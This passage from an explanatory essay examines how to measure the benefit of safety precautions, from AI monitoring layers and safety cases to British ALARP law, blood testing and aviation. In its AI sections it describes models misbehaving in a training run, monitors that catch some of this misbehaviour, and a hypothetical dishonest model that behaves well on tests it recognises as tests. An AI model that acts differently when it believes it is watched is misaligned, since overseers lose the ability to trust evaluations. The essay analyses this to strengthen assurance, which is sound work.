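OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced them. It now groups its protections into four layers. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

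This question is the right one for deciding whether to proceed, but the answer doesn't show how much one safeguard adds. Suppose engineers stage 100 attacks on a system with two safeguards, each of which stops 90 of them alone. The number stopped with both switched on depends on whether they stop the same attacks.

| Safeguards switched on | Successful attacks if both stop the same ones | Successful attacks if they work independently |
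|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 1 |

Testing each safeguard alone gives the same results in both columns, so engineers also have to test the combination. In the middle column, removing either safeguard alone makes no difference, so each seems worthless, but removing both would let every attack through. A safeguard's benefit therefore depends on which others are present. Engineers can measure that benefit with this kind of test if some attacks succeed. If none succeeds with or without the extra safeguard, they are again comparing two records without failures.

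OpenAI came closer to measuring the benefit of one added precaution after it paused the long-running model. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with new safeguards, mainly to evaluate a new monitoring system. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged every missed case to be low in severity. This resembles the interception counts for blood tests.

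However, OpenAI had used lessons from those failures to design the safeguards, so the safeguards should do better on those failures than on new ones. Setting some incidents aside during design and replaying only those would give a fairer result. Even then, the replay would measure only a relative reduction in failures. To calculate how many failures the monitor prevents, OpenAI would also need to know how often such situations arise and how often new kinds of failure appear.

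The burden of a precaution is easier to measure than its benefit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Neither Anthropic's ratings nor OpenAI's guidelines give a comparable figure for how much risk the monitoring removes.

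### How confident an assessor can be

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares frontier AI with aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers in those fields first describe the environment where a system will operate, then look for hazards there and decide what the system must do to avoid them. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this fully, because other people will decide how to use the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly ties a safety case to the context in which people will use the system. For example, a model that is safe enough for editing letters may be too dangerous for running a chemical plant.

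Even for a known use, engineers understand little about how a model produces its answers, so they depend on tests from the outside, such as trying random inputs or attempting to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence, and that developers need better theories to connect what they measure with what they want to know.

Bloomfield and Rushby, like Littlewood and Strigini, separate a system's safety from an assessor's confidence in it. Adding a second, independently developed system probably makes failures much rarer, but they consider it "very difficult to quantify by how much", because the two systems may fail together. The second system therefore improves safety more than it improves confidence.

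A simple guard can improve both. It checks what the main system is about to do, which is often easier than deciding what to do. For example, a short program that blocks every payment above $1,000 works the same way however the model decided to make the payment. Engineers can analyse the program completely, so they could say with some confidence which payments it prevents. But many dangerous actions can't be defined so simply, and nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises every deceptive answer, for instance.

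Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, also requires assessors to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a model is honest, and that a dishonest model would misbehave in 5 percent of the tests it did not recognise as tests and in none of the others. The model passes 100 tests. If a dishonest model would recognise a fifth of the tests, this result raises the assessor's confidence to 99.8 percent. If it would recognise 99 percent of them, confidence rises only to 90.4 percent. Research into whether models recognise tests could therefore strengthen the safety case more than thousands of extra tests would, even though it would not make the model safer.

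In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause harm through cyber misuse. They found it hard to express confidence as a number, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. They propose using language models to estimate the probability that each basic claim in the argument is true. The models would act as the expert panel in a Delphi exercise, making estimates, seeing one another's reasons, and revising their answers. They also suggest a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first.

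This procedure is easier to repeat and inspect with language models than with a panel of people. But similar models may make similar mistakes. Averaging ten estimates reduces the typical error by 68 percent if their errors are independent, and by only about 9 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Estimates from similar models could agree closely and all be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

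The same concern applies if AI systems do more of the safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that the research could go wrong even if no system sabotages it. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear test of success and are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing overall safety assessment with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The calculated risk would then fall while doubt about the argument grew, and under the conservative bound discussed earlier, that doubt limits how safe anyone can claim the system is. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks already measure, so they could use benchmarks to judge whether a method worked.

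## Choosing precautions without a reliable number

Managers and regulators often have to accept or refuse a precaution before anyone can measure what it adds. A rough estimate may be enough, because they only need to know whether the benefit justifies the cost. But when the danger comes from design faults, engineers disagree about whether to estimate the benefit at all.

### Three positions on probabilities

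Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), these engineers argue that nobody can measure such a probability, so demanding one from manufacturers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. The Space Shuttle managers' figure of one loss in 100,000 flights shows that self-deception is a real danger. The engineers are also dissatisfied with current practice and want better methods of checking a system, without attaching a number to the result.

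Others defend certification by good practice. According to a 1992 draft of the aircraft software standard DO-178B, quoted in Littlewood and Strigini's original paper, the standard sets no numerical limits on software errors because its committee looked for a way to do so and found no method whose results it could trust enough. The best argument for this position is that a regulator has to approve or refuse an aircraft now, and an inspector can check whether the developers did the prescribed work. If the regulator instead demanded a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate, the main effect might be to help people sue after an accident. The good service record of aircraft software, discussed earlier, also gives this approach some support.

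Littlewood and Strigini would keep the probabilities and state how little confidence they deserve. They point out that the other two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about frequencies. Choosing between precautions also depends on frequencies. For example, writing a program in a high-level language should reduce coding errors, but it also makes the program depend on the compiler that translates it. A manager can't weigh one effect against the other without some idea of their sizes. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that compliance with a standard gives people little incentive to learn. They write that nobody collects data on how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false.

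Their position is the most useful for comparing precautions, since even a rough probability can show that one matters far more than another. It is less useful when a regulator needs a single figure to compare with a limit, because the stated confidence may be as hard to justify as the failure rate.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law uses both good practice and numbers. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the judgment.

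The law can therefore require a precaution that costs more than it is worth. *ALARP*, a paper about the rule, contrasts this with ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which recommends a safety improvement only if its benefit at least equals its cost. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb given to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

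Many decisions don't need a cost–benefit analysis. Where established good practice fits the situation, HSE expects employers to follow it, and they can't use such an analysis to argue for doing less. The analysis matters most for precautions that go beyond good practice, as further precautions on a fairly safe system often do.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, some of them permanently. At 2003 values, this harm comes to about £37.1 million. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at one in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The benefit of eliminating the risk is therefore

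£37.1 million × 10⁻⁵ × 25 ≈ £9,300

HSE considers a factor of more than ten unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

### When the benefit is known only as a range

Suppose the precaution costs £200,000, and the analysts can only narrow the annual chance of an explosion to between one in a million and one in 10,000.

| Chance of an explosion per year | Benefit over 25 years | Ten times the benefit | Must the company spend £200,000? |
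|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £930 | £9,300 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | £9,300 | £93,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | £93,000 | £930,000 | Yes |

The answer changes at a rate of about one explosion in 46,000 years. Showing that explosions are rarer than this would take 139,000 plant-years without one, by the rule of three, so the company can't settle the question by watching the plant.

Averaging the three figures gives a different answer from using the middle row. If the analysts consider the figures equally likely, the average chance is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Ten times the benefit is then £343,000, and the company should buy the precaution. Because the highest figure accounts for nine-tenths of that average, an analyst who uses only the most typical value can badly understate the benefit.

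HSE also somewhat favours the precaution when estimates are uncertain. It warns in its checklist that they may be off by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious values, a cost less than three times the limit isn't a convincing reason to refuse the precaution. In the middle row, £200,000 is only about twice the limit, so the company would need a better argument.

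This stops a company from using its ignorance as an excuse. But it can also direct money towards the least understood risks rather than the most harmful ones. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report for the British government, the economist Fingleton (2025) blames overly cautious regulation for part of the high cost of nuclear power. He argues that regulators become too cautious because the system punishes failure but can't reward success.

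His review proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that a judge in Britain's highest court criticised the existing test in 2011 as an "unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same change to the review. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry and planned to finalise any changes by the end of 2026.

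The government's main example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government says the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefits, yet it keeps the standard model of radiation risk, in which even the smallest dose does some harm. On that model, the upgrades have a very small benefit, so the case against them depends on their cost.

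A new legal test would leave much of the uncertainty in place. Lowering the factor from ten to one in HSE's example would reduce the spending limit from £93,000 to £9,300. A tenfold error in the estimated chance of an explosion would change the limit just as much.

Judging precautions one at a time can also lead to spending too much. Elvik (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of rationality in road safety policy* that measures which are each worth their cost alone may not be worth their combined cost. Suppose accidents do £100,000 of harm, and each of two precautions would halve them for £40,000. Either alone would prevent £50,000 of harm. Adding the second would prevent only another £25,000, because fewer accidents would be left to prevent, so the two together would cost £80,000 and prevent £75,000 of harm.

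### When better information is worth buying

Before deciding on the £200,000 precaution, the company could pay for a study of the explosion risk. If it values the harm at ten times the usual figure, as in the table, buying the precaution without a study gives an average net benefit of £143,000. After a perfect study, it would buy the precaution only if the chance of an explosion was one in 10,000. This would give a net benefit of about £728,000 in a third of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of £243,000, so the study is worth up to about £100,000.

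The same study would be worth nothing if the precaution cost £5,000 or £1 million, because information has value only if it could change the decision. The company should buy the precaution at £5,000 and refuse it at £1 million, whichever of the three risk levels is correct. Another year without an explosion would also have no value as information, because it would not change the decision.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows how an estimate of software's failure rate can change which precaution to choose. The example is a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. When analysts give the program an implausibly low failure rate, as they commonly do, nearly all the calculated risk comes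 from C, so halving C's failure rate seems to halve the total.

But suppose the evidence about the program supports only a failure rate of 10⁻². If the program and its backup fail independently, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. Halving C's failure rate then removes less than 5 percent of the risk, while halving the backup's removes 45 percent. A company that had spent its money mainly on C could hardly claim to have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

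The company can make this choice without showing that the program is ultra-reliable. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, the program and its backup would contribute only a tenth as much risk as C, so C would again be the part to improve. That would still be true if further testing showed the rate to be 10⁻⁹.

For some small programs, engineers can test every possible input. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs, so a 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours at that rate. The result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in use, which removes one of the main doubts about testing, but the requirements or the test oracle could still be wrong. The method is practical only for programs with very small inputs, because one more 8-bit number would extend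 the test to 39 days, and a second would extend it to 27 years.

Because these methods suit only some software, Ashmore doubts that standards will ever require them. Developers who do only what a standard requires may therefore miss a useful measurement they could easily have made.

### The price of safer blood

People may also buy a precaution after learning that its benefit is tiny, as happened with nucleic acid testing of donated blood, described earlier. In *The cost-effectiveness of NAT for HIV, HCV, and HBV in whole-blood donations*, Jackson, Busch and colleagues (2003) estimated that testing American donations for HIV and hepatitis C would prevent 4 to 7 HIV infections and 56 to 59 hepatitis C infections a year. It would cost $155 million a year with pooled samples, or $428 million if laboratories tested each donation separately. With possible tests for hepatitis B included, they put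 the cost at $4.7 million to $11.2 million per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health), and called this cost-effectiveness poor.

Moving from pooled to separate testing costs even more per infection prevented than the average. If the lower numbers of infections are for pooled testing and the higher ones are for separate testing, pooled testing costs about $2.6 million per infection prevented. Testing each donation separately costs another $273 million and prevents about six more infections, or $45 million each.

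If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the tests cost 47 to 112 times their benefit. Even the British factor of ten would not make them compulsory, nor would it if the estimate were off by a factor of three. The decision to test therefore didn't depend on uncertainty about the number. *Window watchers* (Paxton, 2002) reports that American blood centres had made the tests routine in 1999, despite their cost and immense logistical difficulties. The centres kept using them after Jackson and colleagues published their estimate.

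Safe blood may be worth paying more for than other kinds of safety, because patients who need a transfusion can't inspect the blood or easily refuse it. If they lose trust in the supply, some may turn down treatment that would save them. The test also prepares blood centres for a future epidemic. If infections among donors became ten times more common, the centres would already have the equipment running, and the cost per year of healthy life gained would fall to roughly a tenth.

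The case against testing is that the money could do much more good elsewhere. At $4.7 million per year of healthy life, $155 million buys 33 years. A medical programme that provided each year for $100,000 would give 1,550 for the same money. This assumes that someone would move the money, which a blood centre can't do by itself. Still, trust and insurance are better reasons for having some form of the test than for improving it at $45 million per infection.

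### Designing so that less has to be known

Engineers can sometimes avoid needing a safety system with a very low failure rate. Suppose a chemical process runs out of control once in ten years, and a shutdown system then has to prevent an explosion. To keep explosions to one in 100,000 years, the shutdown system must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, which takes 30,000 failure-free tests to support. If the engineers redesign the process so that it runs out of control only once in 1,000 years, the shutdown system can fail on one demand in 100, and 300 failure-free tests are enough. They still have to justify the figure of once in 1,000 years, but this may be easier if the redesign works by simple means, such as keeping less explosive material on site.

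Littlewood and Strigini recommend this approach for software. British nuclear guidance has the same effect, because it limits how much protection a plant may claim from one program, and a plant that needs more has to get it from separate safety systems. Littlewood and Strigini also advise putting critical functions into simple subsystems that engineers can analyse separately. In 1993 they saw aircraft makers planning instead to combine all the software on an aircraft in a few large computers.

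Another option is to prefer precautions for which people can count the problems caught. Suppose a company can buy a precaution for £4,000 a year that is equally likely to prevent £10,000 of harm a year or none. If the company can never tell whether it works, buying it for ten years gives an expected net benefit of £10,000. If a year of counting shows whether it works, the company can drop it when it doesn't, and the expected net benefit over the ten years rises to £28,000. Blood centres relied on such counts when they dropped the older p24 test for HIV. But managers who bought only precautions with countable results would neglect training and better design.

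Governments can sometimes improve safety without working out how much safety is best. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, argues that calculating the best level of safety for a form of transport may be practically impossible. It may be more productive to address the reasons people take too little care, such as not having to pay for the harm they do to others. Making companies liable for accidents and requiring them to have insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium they have to pay now. This works less well for very rare disasters, because an insurer has little experience for setting the premium and the damage may exceed what the company and its insurer can pay.

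### Putting a system into use in stages

If nobody can show in advance that a system is safe enough, its owners can start with a few copies and add more as experience accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting less strict requirements for some systems early in their lives. A fleet of ten whose aircraft each fail once per ten million hours would have as many accidents a year as a fleet of 1,000 whose aircraft each fail once per billion hours. The requirement for the small fleet is a hundred times easier to demonstrate.

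But each passenger in the small fleet faces a hundred times the risk. Littlewood and Strigini think the decision should then be an openly political one about acceptable risk, instead of depending on technical claims that go beyond the engineers' evidence. Early passengers should at least know that they are accepting more risk than later ones.

A slow start doesn't make the system itself less likely to fail. It limits the damage done before anyone understands the first failure.

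Suppose a design fault causes one crash per 100,000 flight hours, and investigators need a month after the first crash to find it. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 would have another 2.5 crashes on average in that month, while a fleet of ten would have 0.025. But the small fleet would take more than three years on average to have the first crash and reveal the fault.

Staged deployment works only if people can survive the first failure and learn from it in time. It offers little protection from a fault that makes every copy fail on the same date after the whole fleet is in service, or from a failure too large to accept even once.

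### How aviation learned from service

The sociologist Downer (2017) writes in *The Aviation Paradox* that aircraft makers have in effect followed this method for decades. Officially, regulators establish that a new airliner is safe by testing its parts and combining the results in a calculation. Downer argues that this can't work, because no test or model matches the real world closely enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners have generally been as reliable as regulators predicted.

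He argues that regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs so slowly that the old record remains a good guide to the new aircraft. For example, they waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. They also investigate each accident and correct what caused it. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

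If Downer is right, aviation's success doesn't show that engineers can predict the reliability of an unfamiliar system. He argues that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up a similar record, so their regulators have to depend on the tests and models. His account also implies that a precaution that substantially changes a design has a drawback, even if it's an improvement, because it makes the design's past record less relevant.

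Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens when designers depart from the familiar pattern. Only 14 entered service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate he considers at least ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners. The comparison supports him only weakly, because with a single crash the 95 percent interval runs from one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, and Concorde had no fatal crashes until that one in 2000.

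Downer also discusses writers who are less worried about the limits of tests. The historian Walter Vincenti described engineering as a search for what is useful rather than what is true, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most technology, but replies that even a slight mismatch between the test and the real world can make a claim of one failure in a billion hours false.

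Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi challenge Downer's account more specifically. They found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. If the engineers are right, airliners stayed reliable through a larger change than his account would suggest. Downer answers that engineers who call this change radical must be very conservative. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test unless someone defines a small change in advance. Otherwise, a supporter can wait to see whether a change succeeds before calling it small or radical.

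Even small changes to a proven design can be dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a series of small improvements, each left in use long enough to build a convincing record, could lead to ultra-high dependability. But they warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part not built for it, and that software is even less predictable. The changes to MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, each looked modest, and the aircraft belonged to a family with decades of service.
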